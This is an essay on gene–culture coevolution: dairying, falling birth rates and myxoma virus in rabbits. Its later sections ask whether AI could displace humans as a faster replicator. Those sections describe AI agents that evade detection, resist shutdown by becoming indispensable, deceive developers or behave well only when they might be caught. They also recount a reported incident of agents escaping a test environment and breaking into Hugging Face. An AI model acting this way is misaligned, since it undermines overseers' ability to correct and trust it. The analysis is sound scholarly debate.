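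In Azumagakito and colleagues' model, languages changed faster than innate abilities, but they also moved back and forth more, so their measured rate of change fell more steeply as the measurement interval grew. To see which influenced the other, the researchers tested how much knowing the past of one improved predictions of the other. Over intervals of 10 to 110 generations, genes influenced language more than language influenced genes. Over longer intervals, the two influences were about equal.

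Genes could keep up partly because languages in the model could not get far ahead of them. A language that no agent could learn died out, and when each conversation changed languages too much, all of them disappeared within about ten generations. A cultural system that depends on its hosts in this way can't keep changing faster than they adapt, however quickly it changes from one year to the next.

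The two systems may also hardly affect each other. Guttenberg and Rosa evolved small neural networks that exchanged messages, and gave networks more offspring if their neighbours paid attention to their messages. Messages that caused networks to copy them soon appeared, and new ones kept replacing them. When the networks also had to control a simulated two-legged walker, the messages neither helped nor hindered them. The networks could not report in their messages how well they had walked, so useful advice had little chance to spread.

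## What happened where fast and slow replicators shared a host

In the simulations, fast-changing culture could help genes, hold them back or barely affect them, depending on how the programmers linked the two. In a few real cases, a fast replicator and a slow one have also shared the same bodies long enough to compare what became of each. Dairying is the best documented of these cases, because both the milk and the genes left physical traces.

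### Milk came before the genes to digest it

Most mammals largely stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. Many people keep making it as adults, a trait called lactase persistence. In most Europeans with the trait, it is caused by a change in a single letter of DNA.

Researchers generally assumed that dairying and this variant spread together. On this view, a few people who digested milk well would raise more children, their descendants would keep more cattle, and the variant would become more valuable still. Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, tested this idea using ancient pottery. Fat soaks into cooking pots, and milk fat contains a slightly different mix of carbon isotopes from body fat. The team compared 6,899 animal fat residues from 554 sites, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500, with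 DNA from nearly 1,800 ancient people.

The oldest chemical traces of milk come from north-west Anatolia in the seventh millennium BC, and the first farmers brought dairying with them into most of Europe. The earliest known carrier of the genetic variant that lets adults digest lactose, the sugar in milk, lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant became reasonably common only about 2000 BC. People therefore used milk for at least 4,000 years, or some 140 generations, while hardly any adults could digest lactose. They could do so partly because making cheese or yoghurt removes much of it.

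Evershed's group estimate that the variant had an advantage of 1.1 to 1.7 per cent per generation. At that rate, the odds of finding it in a given copy of the gene double every 1,100 to 1,800 years. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* uses the DNA of living Finns to estimate a higher advantage of 2.5 per cent, with a range from 0.3 to 19, and cites an earlier estimate of 9 to 19 per cent. An advantage of 10 per cent would double the odds in about 200 years. Krüttli, Bouwman and colleagues (2014), in *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele*, put lactase persistence at 72 per cent in a medieval German population, so it had nearly reached its modern level in at least one place by AD 1200.

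Even the highest of these estimates is slow compared with how fast diets can change. Milk consumption in China has grown more than 25-fold in five decades, although very few people there have the European variant or any other with the same effect. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, mentions the Mongolian steppe as another place where people drink a lot of milk without such a variant.

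People can drink milk without lactase persistence, which makes the variant's spread puzzling. Among about 333,000 British adults, 92 per cent of those without the variant drank cows' milk, compared with 93 per cent of those with it, and the variant had no meaningful effect on how long people lived or how many children they had. Evershed's group propose that it mattered only when people were starving or already had an infection, because diarrhoea from undigested lactose, a nuisance to a healthy person, could then kill them.

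They tested this by letting the strength of selection vary with different conditions and comparing how well each version explained the ancient DNA. Varying it with the amount of milk in the pots worked no better than keeping it constant. Compared with constant selection, the data were 689 times as probable when selection varied with swings in population size, a stand-in for famine, and 284 times as probable when it varied with settlement density, a stand-in for disease. But these stand-ins are indirect, and a model based on sunlight, which affects the need for vitamin D and calcium, also beat constant selection. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against the old explanation based on milk use than for famine or disease in particular.

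The cultural practice of dairying began before people's genes changed, and it could have survived without that change. Its effects on who lived and died then slowly changed the genes.

### Why small families spread

Herding fed the herders' children, so a family that kept cows tended to pass on both its genes and its knowledge of herding. Small families are harder to explain, because the habit of having few children spread even though it left people with fewer descendants.

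The fall in birth rates also spread fast. Women in England and Wales had nearly five children on average in the 1870s and about two in the 1930s. South Korean women had about six in 1960 and about two by 1983, and a change that large within one generation can't be genetic. The Princeton European Fertility Project mapped Europe's decline province by province. France started about a century before most other countries, where the decline generally began within a few decades of 1900. Provinces that shared a language often started together even if their economies differed. This pattern suggests that an idea passed between neighbours, although later research on smaller districts gives incomes and schooling a larger role.

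Economists usually explain the decline as a trade-off. When education pays well and few children die, parents do better to have two children and school them than to have six and send them out to work. This might even spread more of the parents' genes, if the two educated children had many children themselves. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson checked this in 2012 with records of some 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and all their descendants. The descendants of small families did better at school and earned more, but there were fewer of them, and later generations did not make up the difference.

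Boyd and Richerson offered a cultural explanation for small families in their 1985 book. People tend to copy those in respected positions, such as teachers and managers. Reaching such a position takes years of study and work, which leave less time for raising children. The people others copy therefore have smaller families than average, and the attitudes that kept their families small spread along with their other habits. Lesley Newson and colleagues suggested in 2005 that relatives matter too. A grandmother has a genetic stake in having more grandchildren and may say she wants them, but people who move to a city hear less from her and more from friends who have no such stake. Contraception also made small families easier to have, because the evolved desire for sex used to produce children whether or not people wanted them.

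The small-family norm and the genes of the people who follow it have a conflict of interest, in the biologist's sense that what multiplies one reduces the other. How much harm to those genes a cultural variant can survive depends on how it travels. The number of copies that each carrier leaves in one human generation is roughly

copies = b v + h

Here *b* is the number of children per parent (half the number per couple), *v* is the chance that each child takes up the variant, and *h* is the number of other people who learn it from each carrier. Suppose that couples who follow a large-family norm have four children, couples who follow a small-family norm have two, and 80 per cent of children adopt their parents' norm. Through their own children, followers of the large-family norm leave 1.6 copies each and followers of the small-family norm leave 0.8. If people learned only from their parents,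 the small-family norm would fall from half the population to a third in one generation and a fifth in two. But if each of its followers also wins over one outsider in a lifetime, each leaves 1.8 copies, and the small-family norm grows faster than the large-family norm.

Human genes pass almost entirely from parent to child, so for them *h* is practically zero and anything that lowers *b* is a direct loss. At the other extreme, a celibate priest has a *b* of zero, so his doctrine depends entirely on *h*. Dawkins used celibacy to make the same point in *The Selfish Gene*. But a cultural variant that children learn only from their parents still depends on its carriers' reproduction, however fast it is.

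### Will large families come back?

Some researchers expect the small-family norm to undermine itself. Once nearly everyone follows it, few people are left to adopt it, and those who still have large families produce a disproportionate share of the next generation. If their children inherit the tendency to have large families, through genes or upbringing, average family size should rise again.

Suppose that women average two children with a standard deviation of 1.2. Large families supply more of the next generation, so the average child grows up in a family of about 2.7 children. If children inherit a fifth of that excess, the average rises by about 0.14 children per generation, or half a child in around 90 years. In 2019, Collins and Page included inherited differences in family size in a population forecast and concluded that the world's population would grow larger than the United Nations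 expected.

A religious community can grow much faster. The Amish population of North America grew from about 6,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 by 2024, doubling roughly every 20 years, mostly because the Amish have large families and keep most of their children in the community. If a group like this started at 1 per cent of a population, had five children per couple and kept 85 per cent of them, while everyone else had 1.6 children per couple, it would reach half the population in about five generations, or 125 years.

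The forecast depends heavily on how many children stay in the group. If it keeps fewer than about a third of them, its share of the population shrinks even with five children per couple. The low-fertility norm can also spread to people who stay. The Hutterites, a farming community that shares its property, averaged more than ten children in the middle of the twentieth century and roughly half that a few decades later. In a 2014 model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, fertility eventually rose again when people took their family size partly from their parents, but it could stay low if new low-fertility ways of life kept appearing.

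The small-family norm still prevails in much of the world. South Korea's fertility rate fell to two children per woman in 1983 and to about 0.7 in 2023. Large families could plausibly return over a century or more if new norms stopped emerging, but there is little reason to assume that they will stop. If the Amish example is a guide, the small-family norm would give way to another cultural variant, one that parents pass to their children along with their genes.

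### A virus that killed nearly every rabbit it infected

Insects carry myxoma virus from rabbit to rabbit, so in the formula it depends entirely on *h*. The virus causes a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit, but it kills European rabbits, which had become a serious pest in Australia. The case shows how a slow breeder fares against something that multiplies far faster and can spread even if its host has no offspring. It isn't evidence about culture, because the virus and the rabbit both evolve genetically.

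Researchers released the virus at sites in south-eastern Australia in 1950. It seemed to die out, but in December it spread across much of the region (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015, *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*). It killed up to 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected, and some local populations lost 99 to 100 per cent of their animals.

Within two years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly milder strains had taken over, though they still killed 90 to 99 per cent of infected rabbits. Scientists graded strains by infecting laboratory rabbits, whose ancestors had never met the virus:

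| Grade | Infected rabbits that die | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 13 days or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3A | 90–95% | 17–22 days |
| 3B | 70–90% | 23–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | under 50% | not measured |

Grade 1 soon became rare in the wild, and grade 3 was the most common for the next 30 years. Mosquitoes carry the virus on their mouthparts and pick it up only from live rabbits. If a rabbit becomes infectious after a week, a strain that kills on day 13 has six days to spread, while one that kills on day 20 has 13 days. If mosquitoes pick up the virus at a steady rate during that time, the slower strain leaves about twice as many copies.

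The mildest strains did badly too, because the rabbit's immune system soon brought them under control. In an experiment with fleas, rabbits that stayed ill for several weeks and then died spread the virus best, while rabbits that recovered were poor sources of infection. Selection had therefore favoured strains that killed more slowly, and the benefit to the rabbits was only a side effect.

The rabbits also evolved. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young rabbits that had not yet been exposed to the virus and infected them with the same strain each year. Over seven yearly outbreaks, the share that died fell from 90 to 26 per cent. If resistance has a bell-shaped distribution and a rabbit dies when its resistance is below some threshold, this is a shift of about 1.9 standard deviations in about seven generations, or 0.27 haldanes. That is nearly three times the rate that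 Gingerich calculated for human height.

Rabbits could change this fast because there were at least hundreds of millions of them and they bred every year. Seven human generations would take nearly 200 years. Some rabbits probably already carried gene variants that helped them survive the virus, which killed most of the others. The survivors' descendants could still catch it, but they were less likely to die of it.

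Rabbits' growing resistance then changed which viruses did best. A rabbit might now recover before spreading a strain that would have slowly killed a rabbit in 1950. According to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*, resistance probably drove selection for greater virulence. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that viruses from the 1990s caused a fatal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits, and that some killed them faster than the original strain had.

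The rabbits and the virus came to coexist, but in the early 1990s there were perhaps 5 per cent as many rabbits as before 1950 in farming areas and 25 per cent as many in drier grazing country. Both the virus and the rabbits are still evolving. Needing a host does not always make a fast replicator milder. May and Anderson pointed out in 1983 that a strain becomes milder for this reason only if its harmfulness has no effect on how well or how long it spreads. Myxoma strains that killed very fast or caused very mild illness produced fewer copies.

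### Is culture replacing genes?

In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) propose that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main system of human inheritance, meaning that a growing share of the information that helps people survive and reproduce comes from learning instead of DNA. This claim is much larger than any of the cases above can support alone.

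They argue that if culture can solve a problem within decades, genes that would have solved it over thousands of years lose most of their advantage. They call this cultural pre-emption, and it is a larger version of the way warm clothes hide genes for cold tolerance from selection. For example, a woman whose pelvis is too narrow for a safe birth can now have a caesarean section, survive and have more children, so selection against narrow pelvises weakens. Daughters born this way are slightly more likely to need the operation themselves, which makes people a little more dependent on surgeons.

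Waring and Wood also argue that culture shifts adaptation from individuals to groups. A Caesarean takes hospitals, training and suppliers, and a person's survival depends more and more on belonging to a society that has them. In biology, an evolutionary transition in individuality occurs when things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger whole, as cells did in the first animals. Waring and Wood think humans are going through one, from genetic individuals to cultural groups. They see reduced fertility as one sign that culture can work against individuals' genes.

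Waring and Wood acknowledge that genes have limited culture in the past. Stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years, probably because early humans lacked the brains to improve them. Lumsden and Wilson wrote that natural selection on genes keeps culture "on a leash" and thought that such limits were permanent. Waring and Wood find that the evidence for these limits is weaker in more recent periods. In a 2025 article in *BioScience*, they restated their theory and proposed ways to measure how fast the transition is happening.

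Other researchers had already doubted that humans are undergoing such a transition. Stephen Stearns argued that migration keeps groups too genetically similar for selection between them to complete the transition, and Eörs Szathmáry argued that human groups are too short-lived. Waring and Wood answer that these arguments apply only to genetic groups. Two nations can have much the same genes and still compete through different laws or armies. Selin Kesebir's objection that people, unlike cells in a body, belong to several groups at once and move between them is harder to answer. Waring and Wood say that membership need not be exclusive or permanent as long as groups affect who survives and reproduces, but that makes it difficult to say what would count against the theory.

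Measurement is a bigger problem. The 2021 article has no unit for the share of useful information in genes and culture, and no series of measurements that shows the share changing. It cites Perreault and Lambert's group for culture's greater speed, but those studies measured trait change, and a trait can change quickly without helping anyone to survive. The article acknowledges that data on cultural pre-emption are hard to collect. Its examples show that pre-emption happens, but not that it is more common than the opposite effect, in which culture creates new selection pressures on genes.

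Milk is an example of that opposite effect. People had largely solved the problem of lactose culturally, by making cheese and yoghurt, but the gene variant that lets adults digest lactose still spread through most of Europe.

The word "replacing" can also mislead, because culture can take over more of the work of keeping people alive while depending as much as ever on genes to produce those people. A hospital that saves a baby who would have died has taken over a job that natural selection used to do, but it has also helped pass the parents' genes to the next generation. Waring and Wood guess that in the distant future genes will still hold the design of the human body, and culture will govern those genes.

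### Genes have kept evolving

In 2007, John Hawks and his colleagues argued that human genetic evolution had sped up. Azumagakito and colleagues cite an estimate that human genomes evolved more than 100 times as fast in the last 40,000 years as during most of human evolution. If culture had largely taken over from genes by solving problems first, we might expect genetic evolution to have slowed instead.

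Hawks's group looked for long stretches of DNA that many people share, a sign that a variant spread too recently for reshuffling to break up the DNA around it. They found so many that genes could not always have evolved this fast, or humans and chimpanzees would differ far more than they do. Their main explanation was population growth. A mutation at one particular site takes some 100,000 years to appear in a population of 10,000, but only about 100 years in a population of ten million. Farming and other cultural changes made the larger population possible, so culture may have sped up genetic evolution by giving selection more mutations to work on.

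The method finds new, strongly favoured mutations much more easily than other kinds. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks acknowledges that such scans missed variants that were already common when selection began, such as the O blood type, which protects against malaria. Older episodes of selection also leave fainter traces, so part of the apparent speed-up might arise because recent selection is easier to detect. The figure of 100 is best read as a rough estimate from one method.

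Ancient DNA offers a more direct test, because researchers can track how common a variant was over time. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) used DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. The researchers tested whether each variant's log odds had risen or fallen steadily with time, after allowing for how closely the people were related. This correction is needed because migration can make a variant common without any selection. If herders with a variant for straight hair move in and have children with the locals, straight hair spreads even if it gives no advantage.

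They found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably favoured one variant consistently over another, with a typical strength of about 0.9 per cent per generation. One variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease went from almost none to about 20 per cent of gene copies in 4,000 years, perhaps because it protected against an infection. A variant that makes tuberculosis more likely rose to about 9 per cent, then fell to about 3 per cent in the last 3,000 years. Selection on variants related to immunity was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. Cultural changes could explain this, including new diets, larger settlements and life beside livestock.

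These changes are slow when measured in haldanes. Akbari's group calculated a score from the variants that make skin lighter today, and the average score rose by 1.8 standard deviations in 10,000 years, one of the largest shifts they found. At 29 years per generation, this is about 0.005 haldanes, roughly a fiftieth of the rate at which the rabbits at Lake Urana became resistant. The comparison exaggerates the difference because averages over long periods are usually lower than short-term rates, but no change in the human data looks as fast as the one in the rabbits.

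The number of selected variants is uncertain. Of 38 places in the genome that earlier studies had identified outside the main group of immune genes, 20 did not hold up, mostly because those studies had not fully corrected for the mixing of populations. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* describes a similar case, in which a strong signal of selection in Native Americans turned out to be largely an artefact. The new method could also give false signals, because its raw scores were far more spread out than chance would explain. Akbari's group recalibrated them by finding the score above which variants stopped becoming more likely to affect a measurable trait in living people. The group also estimates that there were more than 3,800 episodes of selection in all, but this figure comes from a list of 7,689 candidates, half of which it expects to be false.

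By their estimate, steady selection caused only about 2 per cent of the changes in how common variants were. The rest came from migration, chance and selection that changed direction.

Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found far fewer cases. They tested 7,244 people from five regions and identified 24 signals of selection in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas and none in Africa or South Asia, probably because they had too little data from those two regions. Even in Europe, where they had the most data, the test would detect only about half of the variants with a 2 per cent advantage, and most of the variants that Akbari's group found have a smaller advantage than that. Colbran and colleagues think many more such variants probably exist, but are unsure how accurately anyone can identify them.

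There is therefore strong evidence that selection continued, but weaker evidence that it sped up. The headline of the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* goes further than the study it announces. Akbari's group did find stronger selection on some kinds of traits. But they think the simplest explanation is that selection on each variant has come and gone, so few variants ever reached everyone. They offer a general increase in selection as a second possibility. Colbran's group found changes in both directions. Selection for lactase persistence in Europe faded over about the last 100 generations, while selection on a gene that affects how people process alcohol grew stronger in East Asia.

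Human genes kept adapting throughout the history of farming, often to conditions that farming had created. By contrast, in the model by Bull, Holland and Blackmore, genes that depended heavily on culture stopped improving once culture evolved about ten times faster. The human evidence counts against the idea that a faster system simply stops a slower one from adapting. It doesn't refute Waring and Wood, because genes could keep evolving while culture accounted for a growing share of human adaptation.

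Culture can also change the direction of selection. Genetic variants associated with more years of schooling today became more common in western Eurasia over the last 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. Akbari's group warns that nobody knows how those variants affected people who had no schools. In Iceland over the past century, selection has instead made the same kinds of variants less common.

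## Whether a faster replicator displaces a slower one

Human genes have kept adapting for thousands of years alongside a culture that changes much faster. Several writers nonetheless predict a replicator takeover, in which a new kind of replicator displaces an older kind that it depended on at first. Speed has a different role in each argument, and it hardly matters in the oldest ones.

### Clay, RNA and robots

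Dawkins wrote in 1976 that new replicators tend to take over, and he thought DNA might already have done so, displacing an earlier replicator and leaving no trace of it. He mentioned Graham Cairns-Smith, a Glasgow chemist who thought the first genes were patterns in clay crystals.

Cairns-Smith gave the full argument in *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life* (1982). He thought RNA and DNA were too complicated to have formed without help, so something simpler must have evolved first, and he proposed clay crystals. Crystals grow in layers, and an irregularity in one layer can reappear in the next. When a crystal breaks, both pieces carry the pattern, so patterns that helped clay to grow and spread would have become more common. Some clays might have done better by making organic molecules, and one of those molecules, an ancestor of RNA, might have begun to copy itself with the clay's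 help. It would then have taken over the clay's functions one by one until it no longer needed the clay.

This argument requires that the old replicator produces the new one, that the new one is useful to it at first, and that the new one can eventually survive alone. It doesn't require the new one to evolve faster. Cairns-Smith thought organic molecules won because they could do more than clay could. Clay's role as an early replicator remains speculative. In 2007 Bart Kahr's group grew new crystals from pieces of old ones, using a salt instead of clay. The new crystals inherited the old defects but also acquired so many new ones that the pattern was useless as a record.

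DNA's takeover from RNA has better support. Many biologists think that early life stored its genes in RNA, as influenza viruses still do. The enzymes that copy RNA usually make far more errors than those that copy DNA, and RNA viruses can evolve around a million times as fast as the animals they infect. But errors limit how much information a replicator can hold. With one error per 10,000 letters, a genome of 10,000 letters has a 37 per cent chance of being copied without a mistake, and a genome of 100,000 letters has a one in 22,000 chance. If the usual account is right, DNA replaced RNA as the store of genes, despite evolving more slowly, because it could carry more information. Cells still use RNA to carry DNA's instructions and to build proteins.

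Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied Cairns-Smith's idea to machines in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that culture already carries much information between generations outside our genes, and that machines do more each year to maintain culture. He thought the takeover would be complete, and DNA displaced, once machines could maintain, build and improve themselves without people. Moravec welcomed this and regarded the machines as humanity's children. Like Cairns-Smith, he made the takeover depend on the new replicator's independence, so a machine that improves quickly but needs people to build its successor would not complete it.

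### Selection among machines

Susan Blackmore, the psychologist who helped to model genes and culture as strings of switches, thinks machines are producing a third replicator after genes and culture. In *Temes* (2010), she argued that one kind of copying can build on the products of another. Genes produced an ape that could imitate, imitation gave rise to culture, and culture produced computers, which copy digital information very accurately and are beginning to vary and select it too. She called this information "temes", and later "tremes". She expected the machines that copy it to spread over the planet as people had done, "only faster".

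In a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Blackmore wrote that the new replicator has arrived once machines do the copying, the varying and the selecting. Her main example of selection by machines, the search engine, did not meet this test because, as she noted, its results depended on earlier searches and on links between pages, and most of those searches and links came from people.

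*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a more detailed argument, in which speed matters more. Hendrycks, a computer scientist at the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development because companies and armies compete and copy whatever works. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning they spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

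Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy its approach. Similarly, if a firm relies on an AI so much in its daily work that nobody dares to switch it off, that AI is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to switch off.

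Hendrycks thinks the number of generations matters, not the number of years. He thinks that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime, which would give such traits many chances to spread. He doesn't expect the usual sources of cooperation to protect people, because reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and selection for helping relatives would favour other AIs over humans.

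His definition of selfishness is very broad, however. He says an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly. Tractors would also count as selfish by that standard, since they reduced the number of jobs for farmhands. So AI could easily turn out to be selfish in this sense while displacing people only from particular jobs.

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection comes from an open environment. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI can pass on what it has learned and can improve its own design, so it need not wait for useful mutations. It also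 argues that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicator will "sooner or later" divert resources that people need to survive.

### What the competition equations say

In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently developed equations for two populations that compete. If *S* is the size of the slow population and *F* the size of the fast one, they are:

growth of *S* = r₁ S (1 − (S + aF) / K₁)

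growth of *F* = r₂ F (1 − (F + bS) / K₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which the populations grow when nothing limits them, and K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities, the sizes at which each would settle alone. The coefficient *a* is how much one member of the fast population lowers the slow population's growth rate, relative to how much one member of the slow population does. The coefficient *b* is the same ratio with the two populations swapped. If *a* is 0.5, two more machines lower the human growth rate as much as one more person does.

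When both populations have settled, neither is growing, so both brackets must equal zero. The growth rates stand outside the brackets, so they have no effect on where the populations settle. The two coexist stably if

a < K₁ / K₂ and b < K₂ / K₁

With equal capacities, both harm coefficients must be below 1. The table shows what happens if the fast population grows 100 times as fast as the slow one.

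| Harm to slow (*a*) | Harm to fast (*b*) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both settle at two thirds of capacity |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | The slow population disappears |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | The fast population disappears |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | One disappears; which one depends on the starting numbers and growth rates |

When both competition coefficients are 0.5, each population settles at (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.25), or two thirds, of its capacity. A growth rate a million times as high would only bring the faster population to that level sooner.

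In the third row, the slow population displaces the fast one, even though the fast one could double in months if it had room. The fast population starts at its full capacity, and the slow one starts at 1 per cent of its own, with a growth rate of 2 per cent a year. Each member of the slow population harms the fast population more than one of the fast population's own members does. The slow population therefore expands, and after about 460 years it has left no room for the fast one.

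Sharing resources therefore doesn't by itself mean that machines will displace people. Sharing makes *a* greater than zero, but when capacities are equal, machines exclude people only if *a* is greater than 1. If the same resources could instead support ten times as many machines as people, people would persist only if each machine harmed them less than a tenth as much as another person would.

Displacement can also happen when the newcomer doesn't replicate at all. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries did the same work for less money, so the people who controlled the animals' breeding bred far fewer of them.

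### How speed can matter after all

Growth rates can decide the result in the last row of the table, where each population harms the other more than itself. If both start at 1 per cent of capacity, the fast one fills the space first and the slow one can no longer grow. But if the slow one is already at capacity, a few newcomers die out, however quickly they could otherwise multiply. Speed is therefore a much bigger advantage in an empty territory, such as a new market, than in one that people already occupy.

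The equations also hold the coefficients fixed, but evolution can change them. The relevant speed is then the rate of trait change rather than the rate of copying. Suppose *a* starts at 0.5, each round of selection among machines raises it by 1 per cent, and each round of adaptation among people lowers it by 1 per cent. If machines go through 25 rounds in a human generation of 25 years and people adapt only once, *a* passes 1 after about 73 years. If capacities are equal, the slow population can then no longer persist.

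If people could cut *a* by 22 per cent in each generation, it would stay near 0.5. Genes change far too slowly for that, but laws, prices and technical defences can change several times in a generation. People can therefore respond to machines at the speed of culture, so comparing machines with human genes exaggerates people's disadvantage.

Selection doesn't always raise *a*, either. A large species of finch had arrived on Daphne Major in the Galápagos, and it ate most of the big seeds during a drought in 2004. The smaller resident species evolved smaller beaks, suited to seeds that the newcomer left alone, which would have reduced competition between the two. Selection on a virus can also make it milder, as happened at first with myxoma virus in rabbits.

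Faster adaptation is therefore dangerous to the slower side if it makes the faster side do more harm and the slower side can't respond in time. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect this from AI, but he doesn't estimate anything like *a*. A large number of generations can't substitute for that estimate, because it would multiply the effect of selection in whichever direction selection pushed.

### Whether ideas and models are replicators

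The takeover arguments also assume that culture and AI consist of things that make copies of themselves. The anthropologist Dan Sperber questioned this for culture in 2000. If one person draws a five-pointed star, a second copies the drawing, a third copies the second's, and so on, the tenth star will still be a good star, even though no one copied accurately. Each person recognised a star, ignored the wobbles and drew a new one from what they already knew. A meaningless scribble copied the same way would soon change beyond recognition. In Sperber's view, most culture is stable because people reconstruct it as they do the star.

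The psychologist Liane Gabora argued in 2004 that an idea is not a replicator because it contains no instructions for making another idea like it. She thought whole minds come closer to being replicators, as each one builds a connected picture of the world from pieces that others pass on. An evolutionary blogger and former meme enthusiast described similar doubts in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009) and called Blackmore's case for a third replicator "handwaving".

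Blackmore thinks some cultural items are discrete and form lineages, though she acknowledges that not all do. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd gave a stronger reply in 2002, with models in which a population adapts culturally even though every learner changes what they learn. This objection therefore weakens the comparison between ideas and genes more than it weakens the claim that culture evolves by selection.

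Sperber's point applies to successive AI models but not to copies of a single model, because a computer copies a file exactly. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, and it resembles the last one partly because they use similar data and methods. Hendrycks counts this as inheritance, which is reasonable because selection requires only resemblance. But counting this way also gives fewer generations. If a company puts a model on a million servers in a day and replaces it six months later, it has made a million copies, but there has been only one round of variation and selection.

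Models could in principle produce the variation themselves. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model reproduced with heritable variations, and selection improved how well it replicated. Most mutations were lethal, and a lineage that came to copy itself perfectly stopped evolving. The model also relied on its environment to run and train it, as a virus relies on a cell. The experiments show that AI can meet the definition of a replicator, but they selected only for copying, so they provide little evidence about whether such a lineage would become better at anything else.

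### Domesticated machines

In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue against Hendrycks that dogs also evolve but haven't displaced their owners. An essay for Human Progress explains that an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. Breeders don't breed dogs that attack people, so selection favours dogs that suit their owners. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI developers decide which models to keep, change and copy, so by this standard today's AI is more like a dog than a cat.

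The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to argue that selection will apply to AI, also helps to show what breeders can do. If *z* is a trait and *w* is the number of copies that an agent leaves, then

change in average z = cov(w, z) / w̄ + average(w Δz) / w̄

The bar marks an average. The first term measures selection and is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how copies differ from the agent they came from, including any changes people make on purpose. Suppose half of all agents deceive their users, and these agents leave 1.1 copies each while honest ones leave 1. Selection then raises the deceptive share by 2.4 percentage points in one round. If developers find and repair 5 per cent of the deceptive copies, they lower the share by 2.6 points, so it falls slightly overall.

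Meeting the conditions for natural selection is therefore not enough for selection to dominate. Hendrycks's argument holds only if the first term outweighs the second, which depends on how well people can find what they want to remove.

Whether deception spreads also depends on how often developers inspect the agents. If 1 per cent of agents are deceptive and developers check after every round, they have to repair about 9 per cent of the deceptive ones to hold the share steady. If they check only once every 25 rounds, the share reaches about 10 per cent between checks, and they have to repair nine in ten deceptive agents to bring it back to 1 per cent. Speed matters because the agents reproduce faster than people inspect them. Developers could offset this by automating inspections or by limiting how often agents can be copied.

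The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives a reason to think that AI will be harder to breed safely than animals. Farmers selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait makes an animal better at escaping. Developers select AI for intelligence, which may make it better at deceiving them. Critics and defenders of the takeover argument agree that an AI need not match human intelligence to be dangerous. Rabies, for example, changes the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence.

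Müller's group add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour because they can't understand its inner workings, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, testers who try 10,000 tasks have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. Over a million uses, the model would be expected to fail this way about ten times.

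In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders selected dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He also denies that current AI deceives in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if birds mistake them for real ones, whereas a language model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools a particular user.

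The comparison with dogs is reassuring about ordinary faults but less so about hidden ones, because an AI, unlike a dog, may be able to recognise that it is being tested. Boudry's point about deception also seems too strong. A single lie may not affect how many copies of a model people make, but if users prefer models that flatter them, companies will train and sell more of those. *AI and Evolution* notes that people will tend to shut off AIs that show no concern for human welfare, which selects against selfishness. A selfish AI could avoid being shut off by behaving well whenever it might get caught. The disagreement depends largely on how much harder AI becomes to control as it grows more capable, which neither side has measured.

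A reader of Boudry's essay objected that OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That July 2026 incident is good evidence that confinement can fail, but weaker evidence that domestication has failed, because a feral population would have to keep reproducing outside human control and vary in ways that affected how many copies survived.

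### Replicators that need their makers

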